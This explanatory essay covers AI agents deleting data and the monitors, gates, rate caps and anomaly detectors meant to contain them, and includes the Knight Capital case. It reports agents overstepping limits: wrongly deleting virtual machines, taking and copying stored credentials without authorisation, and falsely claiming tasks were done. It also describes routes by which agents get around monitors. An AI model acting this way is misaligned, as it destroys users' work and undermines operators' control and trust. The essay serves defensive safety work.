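In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

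TV4's programme director then denied that an independently acting AI agent was responsible. After an investigation, the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but it hasn't published the details. As with Cost Explorer, an agent could still have acted wrongly even if a person made a mistake in granting it access. But only anonymous sources say AI was the cause, so the case shouldn't count as an established agent failure.

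The failure of the backup is less disputed. TV4's programme director named it as the main problem, and it would have been a problem no matter who deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

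An agent can also reach systems beyond its operator's own. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing acted on a US police website and other outside systems, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

### How often do agents take destructive actions?

Incidents show how bad a deletion can be, but not how often agents attempt one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its Sol, Terra and Luna models, contains some evidence on this. OpenAI planted users' changes and data in tasks to test whether models would accidentally overwrite them. A perfect score was 1.

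| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of tasks, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, compared with 12% for the older GPT-5.5. These tasks were traps, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. The comparison may also be uneven, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. The scores measure only whether a model overwrote data, not how much harm losing that data would have caused.

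OpenAI also cut off records of its staff's coding sessions partway and had each model continue them with simulated tools. Sol more often did things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model, although it describes the absolute rates as low. The simulation was fairly realistic. When an AI judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. But OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from what customers do.

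In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a server. Sol couldn't find them under the names it had, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others, which may have lost unsaved work. In another case, Sol couldn't read some cloud files, so it searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without authorisation. The PocketOS agent had also searched for a credential after meeting an obstacle.

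OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to a tendency to treat actions as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited them. Giving such an agent any unnecessary permission is a risk, because the agent may use it when the expected method fails.

After the release, users also reported destructive actions by the agent. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent reported that it had mistakenly run destructive tests and cleared a database's tables. The investor Matt Shumer said the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He acknowledged that he had switched on full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer.

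### Counts without a denominator

Several companies and databases that count such incidents get very different results. Danilchenko lists four deletions of live data in ten months, and Adversa AI nine cases in fourteen months. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, count 65 cases in which agents deleted data or code between September 2023 and May 2026. They work for Cyera, a data-security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

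Halamish and Tokarev used a language model to sort 7,246 public records, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases and say 188 of them caused harm without an outside attacker. Their three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither total, and they don't explain the difference.

Some entries repeat early or disputed claims. A month after Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, Halamish and Tokarev reported it as permanently lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry partly written by AI, also records significant data loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the Cost Explorer events as allegations, but its automatic classification names AI as the main cause, which is disputed.

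Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several users' losses in one entry. Another database could count each user separately and report several times as many incidents from the same events.

Even a perfect count of deletions wouldn't give the risk per task, because nobody has published how many tasks agents performed with permission to delete live data. Sixty-five deletions would mean one per million tasks if there were 65 million such tasks, and one per ten million if there were 650 million. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that many incidents never become public, so the number of deletions is uncertain too.

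The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. If reported cases rose tenfold while agents did twenty times as much work, the rate per task would have halved. Greater press interest could also raise the count, even if agents behaved no differently.

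These counts also can't show whether agents delete more than people do. That comparison needs the number of deletions by people with similar permissions doing similar work, and databases of AI incidents don't include people's mistakes. Amazon may be better placed than most to make the comparison, if it records which changes to its live systems its engineers made with AI tools.

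## Automated enforcement of constraints

An agent can break an instruction in its prompt, as the PocketOS agent reportedly did. An automatic mechanism outside the agent enforces constraints without relying on the model to obey them. It checks each action against stated rules and blocks or alters any action that breaks one, even if the agent misread or overlooked the rule.

### The same rule in a prompt and outside it

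Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested the difference with a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The agent had the airline's policy in its instructions, but its tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbade. For example, it could cancel an ineligible booking without getting an error. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported a problem.

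The researchers then added four gates, short programs that run before a change takes effect. Each gate checks the proposed action against the current data and either allows it or rejects it with a reason. Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task showed almost the same gain.

In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so at most once in 16. A firmer prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent's mistake was to believe the customer, whereas the gate checked the booking. Firmer prompts might have worked on the other tasks, but the researchers didn't test them there. Some of the gain may also come from the reasons the gates gave, which the agent could use to fix its mistakes.

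A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, which blocked at least one action in 43 of its 250 runs. The test wasn't repeated, and some of the blocks may have been wrong, but the result suggests that better models still attempt forbidden changes.

Gates add little where the tools already enforce the policy. In a simulated shop whose own tools rejected forbidden requests, similar gates brought no improvement, and an error in one gate blocked valid second attempts.

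### Requirements for a reference monitor

Security engineers call a mechanism that checks every action before it takes effect a reference monitor. James Anderson set out three requirements for one in 1972, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies them to agents:

- Every action passes through the monitor.
- Nobody can tamper with it, including the program it controls.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

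Agents can easily get around a monitor without meaning to. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world. A common design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, but the gateway checks only requests that go through it. If the agent can also run scripts, a script may open its own connection to a database. Five of the 15 routes, including jobs the agent schedules for later, escape every design except a monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

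A kernel monitor covers nearly everything but records little about content. In the mug shop, a gateway could read an agent's request to charge 7 euros for a case of mugs, but it would miss a script that writes the price straight to the database. A kernel monitor would record the script's connection but not the price. The simplest solution may be to stop the pricing agent from running scripts. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 routes, so their conclusions about the others rest on analysis of the designs.

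An agent might also tamper with a monitor while trying to be helpful. Suppose the shop keeps its price limits in a file that the pricing agent can edit. When the monitor rejects a price, the agent may conclude that the limit is out of date and change it. Editing the file must therefore require a login that the agent doesn't have and can't find, unlike the token that the PocketOS agent found.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action through so that a faulty monitor wouldn't block valid work. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) instead halt all of a robot's actions, though they warn that halting can also cause failures when time is short. For the mug shop, halting would leave yesterday's prices on the website, which is probably better than letting an unchecked agent change them.

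### "Never" and "eventually"

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a program's actions and halting the program can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. One example is "the shop never offers a case of mugs for less than 60 euros". Any violation begins with a particular action, and the monitor can halt the agent just before it.

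The monitor can't enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen, such as "every customer who returns a mug eventually gets a refund". If the agent hasn't paid after a week, it may still pay tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A 14-day deadline makes violations detectable, but halting the agent on day 14 doesn't pay the customer.

An agent that does nothing satisfies every "never" rule. A monitor could prevent all wrong price changes by refusing every change, but the shop's old prices would become wrong as the supplier's costs rose. The shop therefore needs another way to ensure that useful work gets done.

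A monitor with more powers can enforce more constraints. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that can hold back an action's effect and release it later, so it isn't limited to allowing the action at once or halting the agent. The mug shop could go further and have the monitor pay overdue refunds itself. But then the monitor would need the refund amount and permission to pay it, which would make the monitor harder to verify and create new ways for it to fail.

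### Five kinds of rule

Rules differ in how much the monitor has to know to apply them.

| Kind of rule | Example in the mug shop | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The pricing agent may change prices but not delete tables | The agent's identity and the requested operation |
| Value limit | A case of mugs may not cost less than 60 euros | The proposed price |
| Limit on totals or speed | At most 15 price changes a minute | A running count |
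| Order of actions | The agent must read the supplier's price before changing its own | A record of earlier actions |
| Condition on current state | No discounts on products that are out of stock | The current stock |

Permissions and value limits often work together. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to post a summary on the messaging service Slack and may send messages there only to a user called alice. A value limit can also be based on a model instead of a fixed number. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that help maintain machines, rejects values that are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine.

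Enforcing rules about the order of an agent's actions requires keeping track of what it has already done. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocks changes to any record that the agent hasn't read in the current session. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that can take certain tools away after an agent reads untrusted text, which might contain hidden instructions.

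*Tether* (2026) gives a more complicated example, in which an agent may not upload a file that it copied from any server on a list and hasn't rewritten since. The monitor can apply this rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. If the agent instead has one tool that runs any command, the monitor receives only a line of text for each action and can apply the rule only approximately.

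The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) enforces conditions on state by calculating the state that would follow each action and blocking the action if the rules forbid that state. Suppose the mug shop's warehouse has room for 300 more cases, and the stock agent places two orders for 200 cases each. A limit of 250 cases per order would allow both, but a rule that total stock must fit in the warehouse would block the second.

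### Replacing an action instead of blocking it

Shielding replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one so that the agent can carry on. The replacement may still be a mistake if the original action was completely wrong and not just slightly outside the limit. If the pricing agent tries to charge 7 euros for a case of mugs and the minimum is 60, a shield would set the price to 60. Blocking the change would be better here, because the correct price is 84 euros and the shop would lose 24 euros on every case sold at 60.

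Shielding makes more sense for machines that move, since stopping can be dangerous and the right kind of action may still be too forceful. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot proposes to pick up an object in a space it shares with people. The system allows this but reduces the force and speed.

The choice of replacement action matters too. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) includes a rule for self-driving cars that applies when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. It sets safe distances for following, yielding and overtaking, so the car can keep driving smoothly. A rule that a language model wrote for the same purpose made the car brake to a sudden stop for any obstacle within five metres. This would avoid the obstacle but could cause a collision with the car behind.

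The agent also needs to know about the replacement. If its records show a price of 7 euros while the website charges 60, it will misread the next day's sales. *Kairos* similarly requires the monitor to tell the agent when it refuses an effect it was holding back.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in conventional trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight had set limits that might have contained the damage, but no program enforced them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, explains what happened.

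Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting switched on Power Peg on that server. Because its counter was out of place, Power Peg kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

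In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it owned. Its trading also disturbed the market. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Hardly any of these trades would have looked alarming on their own. They covered about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 per trade, and the final loss averaged about $115 per trade. A limit on the size of single orders would probably have allowed nearly all of them. Knight had a rule that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even where the rule applied, it couldn't stop unwanted orders at normal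 prices.

A limit on the total was much more promising, and Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unwanted trades. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight hadn't linked the account to any control that could stop orders, so the router kept sending them. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

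Enforcing the $2 million limit therefore depended on people. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades took place. It sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from because the account held trades from several sources.

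Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way.

The SEC named two missing controls that would probably have stopped the losses early:

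- **Comparing orders out with orders in.** Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. A check just before orders left the router could have caught the fault as soon as it traded more shares than a customer had asked for.
- **Linking a firm-wide capital limit to order entry.** This would have acted later, once Knight's total exposure reached the limit, but it would have worked whatever the cause. With trading this fast, the total also has to include orders that the firm has sent but not yet completed, which Knight's position limits left out.

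US regulations already required both kinds of control. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take them over set credit or capital limits. They must also block orders that appear to be duplicates and orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, either individually or over a short period.

Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. According to the SEC (2013), the case against Knight was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

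### A speed limit for the mug shop

The mug shop's agent normally makes 10 price changes a minute. Suppose a fault raises this to 200 a minute for 12 minutes, until somebody repairs it. Without a limit, 2,400 changes go live, but a cap of 15 a minute would reduce that to 180. The cap applies no matter what is wrong with the prices or why the agent has sped up.

The period over which the cap counts matters. A limit of 900 changes an hour allows the same average rate, but the faulty agent could use the whole allowance in four and a half minutes, making 900 changes during the fault instead of 180.

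A simple cap also blocks changes whether they are good or bad. Suppose 10 of the agent's 200 changes a minute are normal, and 15 of the 200 go through at random. Over the 12 minutes, only about 9 of the 120 normal changes would go live, along with 171 faulty ones. It would be better to stop the agent once it has been at the cap for a while. If it were stopped after two minutes, 30 changes would go live.

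The owner must set the cap high enough for busy days. If a supplier sends a new price list for 900 products, an agent capped at 15 updates a minute needs an hour to update them all. She could raise the cap temporarily, but it would then offer less protection while the agent was working from a new, untested file.

A fault that doesn't change the agent's speed is worse because the rate cap never takes effect. If every price is wrong but the agent still makes 10 changes a minute, 180 wrong prices go live in 18 minutes. A limit on the total value of price cuts might catch this if the wrong prices are too low. AWS plans a similar limit on how much capacity one load balancer can lose, which would restrict the total damage without judging whether each removal is correct.

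### Systems built for language-model agents

Several recent systems apply such rules to language-model agents. In AgentSpec, a small language created by Wang and colleagues, each rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response. The response can be to stop the action, carry out a different one, have the model reconsider or ask a person.

Progent is mainly a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Progent keeps a list of the actions the agent may take for its current task and blocks everything else. A language model writes the list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then checks whether each change would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval, as 6% of changes did in one set of tests. Otherwise, the change takes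 effect automatically.

CaMeL, another defence against injection, takes the agent's plan only from the user's request and tracks where each piece of data came from. It could then, for example, prevent a payment from going to an address found in a stranger's email. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. But Shi and colleagues point out that it requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces the work the agent can do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in Python, a programming language with features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of data.

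| Source and test | Harm, without and with enforcement | Effect on useful work | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robot tasks | Hazardous tasks completed: up to 79%, depending on the hazard; then none | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Researchers |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Successful attacks: 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same | A language model, plus general rules from researchers |
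| Shi and colleagues, a second test, ASB | Successful attacks: 70.3%, then 3.9% | About the same | A language model |
| Qin and colleagues, simulated robot | Unauthorised actions carried out: 100%, then 3.8% | No valid action blocked | Researchers |

These results are impressive, but the tests favoured the systems. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards they were about to test. Qin and colleagues found no wrongly blocked actions, but they attribute this to an unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions and expect some wrongful blocks in real use. Because their checks run before an action, they also can't catch a problem that starts during it, such as a person walking up to a moving robot.

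Progent's results concern attacks, which usually involve an action that the task doesn't need. A pricing agent that mistakenly charges 7 euros for a case of mugs is still using the right tool on the right product, so a list of permitted actions wouldn't stop it unless the list also limited the price.

Some of the protection also came from people. In Wang and colleagues' coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers reviewed them and allowed 58 as harmless. Without a reviewer, the system would have to block those 58 or let some risky programs through. Qin and colleagues' system requires human approval for certain risky requests, and the share of unauthorised actions it blocked fell from 97.2% to 79.3% when they removed that requirement. An unattended robot could refuse all such requests, but then it could never do that work.

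These checks hardly delay the agent, unlike human review. Wang and colleagues measured delays of milliseconds, and Qin and colleagues' checks took less than a microsecond in simulation, although communication between programs would add to the delay on a real robot. A shop that now needs ten reviewers for 600 price changes an hour could check them all automatically without a queue.

Writing good rules is the harder problem. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write them, the rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model hadn't seen and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files mentioned in the model's examples. Others were too broad. For example, a rule meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

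An automated check can be consistent and still be wrong. When Reddy and colleagues checked their gates' decisions, the gate for cancellations had been right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the gate for baggage had been wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Both were short, fixed programs that always gave the same answer for the same input. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern about Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

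An agent can still fail a task when a gate correctly blocks an action. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. The gates prevented forbidden changes, but the customer still didn't get what she needed.

### Gaps in the rules

Nobody can write a rule for every possible mistake. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded with measures against that problem, such as making the system stop quoting after a trade and adding a test-data check to a list. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, for any reason.

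Rules can limit damage whatever its cause. For example, a firm can cap its total exposure without anticipating test data or Power Peg. Rules can also block everything they don't explicitly allow, as Progent does, so that a missing rule stops useful work instead of letting a harmful action through. Neither approach catches a wrong price that falls within every limit.

An agent can also do harm through a series of permitted steps. Suppose a rule forbids cutting a price by more than 30% in a single change. The pricing agent cuts the price of a case of mugs from 84 euros to 58.80, sees sales rise and cuts it again. After seven 30% cuts, the case costs 6.92 euros. A rule that compares each new price with the price at the start of the day would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the need for it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* checks only single actions and leaves rules about sequences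 to future work.

The same problem arises when several agents share the work. If three pricing agents each have a cap of 15 changes a minute, together they can make 45. The monitor needs to count all their changes together, just as Knight needed a limit for the whole firm as well as for some of its trading groups.

Finally, a correct rule can give the wrong answer if its data is out of date. Suppose a rule forbids the shop to sell below cost, and its records show that a case of mugs costs 60 euros. The supplier raised the price to 90 euros this morning, but the shop updates its records only at night. The monitor allows a price of 84 euros, and the shop loses 6 euros on every case. Checking the rule as part of the write, which prevents many stale checks, doesn't help here because the record itself is old.

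Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The shop's monitor could refuse any price based on a cost more than an hour old. But the shop would then need new costs from its supplier every hour, and if the supplier's system went down, the agent couldn't change any prices until that system came back.

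## Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection estimates what is normal for an agent, or for the system it acts on, and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from that. It can catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule against, but the behaviour it flags may be unusual without being wrong.

Whether an event is unusual depends on what it is compared with. *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025) lists three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, like a case of mugs priced at 7 euros. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting, like a January sale held in November. A collective anomaly is a group of events that look normal separately but not together, like Knight Capital's runaway trades, hardly any of which would have looked alarming alone.

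### Unusual and harmful are different things

Suppose the mug shop has a rule that a case of mugs can't cost less than 60 euros, and a detector that compares each price change with past ones.

| Change | Harmful? | Breaks a rule? | Looks unusual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case of mugs goes from 84 euros to 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The delivery charge, which the agent has never touched before, goes from 5 euros to 0 | Yes | No, nobody wrote one | Yes |
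| A case of mugs goes from 84 euros to 78 because the agent misread a rival's price | Yes | No | No |
| A discontinued teapot goes from 40 euros to 12 at the owner's request | No | No | Yes |

The detector is most useful for the delivery charge, because no rule covers it. It misses the 78-euro case and raises a false alarm about the teapot. The owner could make it sensitive enough to catch the 78-euro case, but then it would flag every ordinary 7% price cut too.

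Harmful actions that look normal also occur in more realistic settings. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues describe a user who wants to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find a free slot. Every tool call succeeds, so the logs show no errors. A rule requiring the agent to confirm the new appointment before cancelling the old one would have prevented this. Their other example is harder for both rules and detectors to catch. An expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, following the same steps it would for a valid claim.

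Harmless anomalies are also common. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 command-line runs by coding agents. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent later corrected. A detector that raised an alarm at every error would interrupt most of the runs that would have succeeded.

### What to watch

Checking each action on its own can give the earliest warning, because the check can run before the action takes effect. But it misses harm that comes from a combination of actions, as in the appointment example.

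A detector can instead monitor sequences of actions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual series of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly. These alerts work well for detecting an agent stuck in a loop, but less well for detecting one that stops too early or reaches the wrong result in a few normal-looking steps.

Monitoring outcomes in the live system, such as orders, refunds and stock levels, can reveal a fault whatever its cause. But it reveals the fault late, because customers have to respond to a wrong price, for example, before the sales figures look abnormal. Misreading outcomes can also cause harm, as when AWS's health checks removed working machines.

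Finally, a detector can compare what the agent reports with the actual state of the system. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished a task but the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. False success made up 45% of failures in simulated airline work and 48% in retail, but only 3% in a telecom test where the simulated customer could check the state independently. The difference suggests a second source of information helps, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

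Comparing the report with the state still misses a mistake that the agent reports accurately. If the pricing agent mistakenly sets a case of mugs to 7 euros and reports that price, the report matches the state. Pakhomov and colleagues' grid task produced many such cases, in which an agent entered the wrong value and the record accurately showed what it had entered.

### Why most alarms can be false

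Suppose the mug shop's detector catches 90% of wrong prices and has a false alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it flags 2% of correct ones. Of the agent's 600 price changes an hour, 6 are wrong and 594 are correct. The detector therefore raises:

- 6 × 0.90 = 5.4 true alarms an hour
- 594 × 0.02 = about 11.9 false alarms an hour

Only 5.4 of about 17.3 alarms, or 31%, are real, because there are 99 correct prices for every wrong one. The detector flags about 2% of correct prices by mistake, and that rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real.

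Whether 31% is good enough depends on what an alarm sets off. A person who spends a minute on each alarm needs about 17 minutes an hour to find 90% of the wrong prices, which is far less work than reading all 600. But if the shop stops an unattended agent at every alarm, it will stop the agent every three and a half minutes, usually for no reason. People may also learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong. (Knight's staff failed to act on 97 warning emails, though nobody had designed those as alerts.)

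### Adding up weak evidence

One flag is weak evidence of a fault, but several flags close together are much stronger. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to add them up, known as the cumulative sum test or CUSUM. It keeps a running score, S, which it updates after each observation x:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(xₜ) / f(xₜ)])

Here f(x) is the probability of the observation under normal conditions, and g(x) is its probability after the fault. An observation raises the score if it is more likely after the fault and lowers it if it is more likely under normal conditions. The score never falls below zero, so a long normal period can't delay the detection of a later fault. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

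Suppose the owner wants to know when the share of wrong prices jumps from 1% to 20%. The detector in the previous example flags 2.88% of all changes in normal conditions and 19.6% after the jump. A flagged change therefore adds ln(19.6/2.88) = 1.92 to the score, and an unflagged one adds ln(80.4/97.12) = −0.19. The ratio is roughly ten to one, so the shop can add 10 points for each flagged change and subtract 1 for each unflagged one. A single false flag raises the score from 0 to 10, and ten unflagged changes, which take the agent about a minute, bring it back to 0.

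The table gives the average results for three thresholds, assuming that flags are independent of each other and that the score is zero when the fault begins.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after the fault begins | Wrong prices by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 hour | 1.6 minutes | 3 |
| 30 points | 8 hours | 2.5 minutes | 5 |
| 40 points | 57 hours | 3.3 minutes | 7 |

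Raising the threshold by 10 points adds just under a minute of delay but makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer. The best threshold depends on how the cost of a few more wrong prices compares with that of a needless stop. To get far fewer false alarms, the shop gives up on catching isolated errors, so the usual 6 wrong prices an hour will almost never set off the test.

No test does better than CUSUM on one standard measure, the worst-case delay in detecting a change. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Gary Lorden showed that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the measure pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful data before the change.

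These proofs also assume that f and g are known, as *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) makes explicit. The shop can estimate f from past records but has to guess g, because the owner doesn't know how the agent will fail next.

### The cost of delay

If every price suddenly goes wrong, the detector flags 90% of changes, and the test with the 30-point threshold raises an alarm after three or four of them. The speed of the alarm depends on the detector recognising wrong prices individually.

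If the agent instead starts using last year's costs, every new price is slightly too low, but none looks strange. The first sign of trouble, an unusual number of orders, appears 12 minutes later. By then the agent has set 120 wrong prices at its normal rate of 10 changes a minute. A speed cap doesn't prevent any of them. Detecting the problem within 3 minutes would reduce the number to 30.

Coding agents show a similar delay. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the error that decided the outcome typically occurred at step 7 and first became visible at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when another command reported that the folder wasn't a code repository.

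The next experiment tested whether a live monitor could do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judged whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered. When the monitor answered yes, it was right 82% of the time, and it flagged only 2–3% of the early parts of successful runs. But it caught at most 28.8% of the failures that had passed that point, and it flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before it.

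The monitor did best when it had the task's main requirements. With only the task's name, it caught 18.2%. For requirements the agent had ignored, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. A detector may therefore need a statement of what the agent is supposed to achieve, even though it doesn't need a rule for each fault.

Waiting for more evidence makes detection more accurate. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An AI monitor watching another model search the web scored 0.680 halfway through the runs and 0.806 at the end. Waiting until the end only uses some extra computing time when the agent is just searching, but an agent that changes live state has already done its damage by then.

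*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, warns that old observations and slow monitors can both delay alarms. It recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the cost of intervening, as well as accuracy.

### An experiment with planted faults

In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues test how much an early alarm helps. They built 32 small tasks in configuration management, order processing, incident recovery and data publication. They ran each task three times, for a total of 96 runs. In 72 runs they altered one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it choose the wrong order, skip a policy check or rely on an outdated observation. They left the other 24 runs unaltered.

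Each change to an order left a permanent audit record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could correct the order but couldn't erase the record of its mistake. Runs were therefore scored on both functional correctness, meaning the final state was right, and safety, meaning the agent had avoided unsafe operations. A run had to meet both criteria to pass overall.

They compared four arrangements, each of which added something to the one before:

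| Arrangement | Passed overall | Correct final state | Safe | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 8.00 |
| Repair after a failed run | 50.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| Detection during the run | 85.4% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 12.48 |
| Identifying the step that caused the fault | 87.5% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Repair at the end of a run fixed nearly every final state but did not make the runs safer, because the unsafe operations had already happened. Detection during the run stopped the agent before many of these operations, raising the number of safe runs from 48 to 84 out of 96. In the other 12 runs, the agent took an irreversible action before the next check. Identifying the step that caused the fault shortened recovery but repaired only two more runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

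The detector caught all 72 faulty runs and didn't interrupt any of the 24 clean ones. It may do worse on live systems, because the researchers planted the faults, one per faulty run, in short tasks with a clear right answer. The test also had little chance to produce false alarms, since only 24 runs were clean. A detector that wrongly interrupts 12% of clean runs would still have about a 5% chance of interrupting none of the 24.

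The agent and the detector ran on the same language model, deepseek-v4-flash. This caused no trouble here, perhaps because the faults came from the researchers and not from the model. If the agent had misread a refund policy on its own, the detector might have misread it in the same way.

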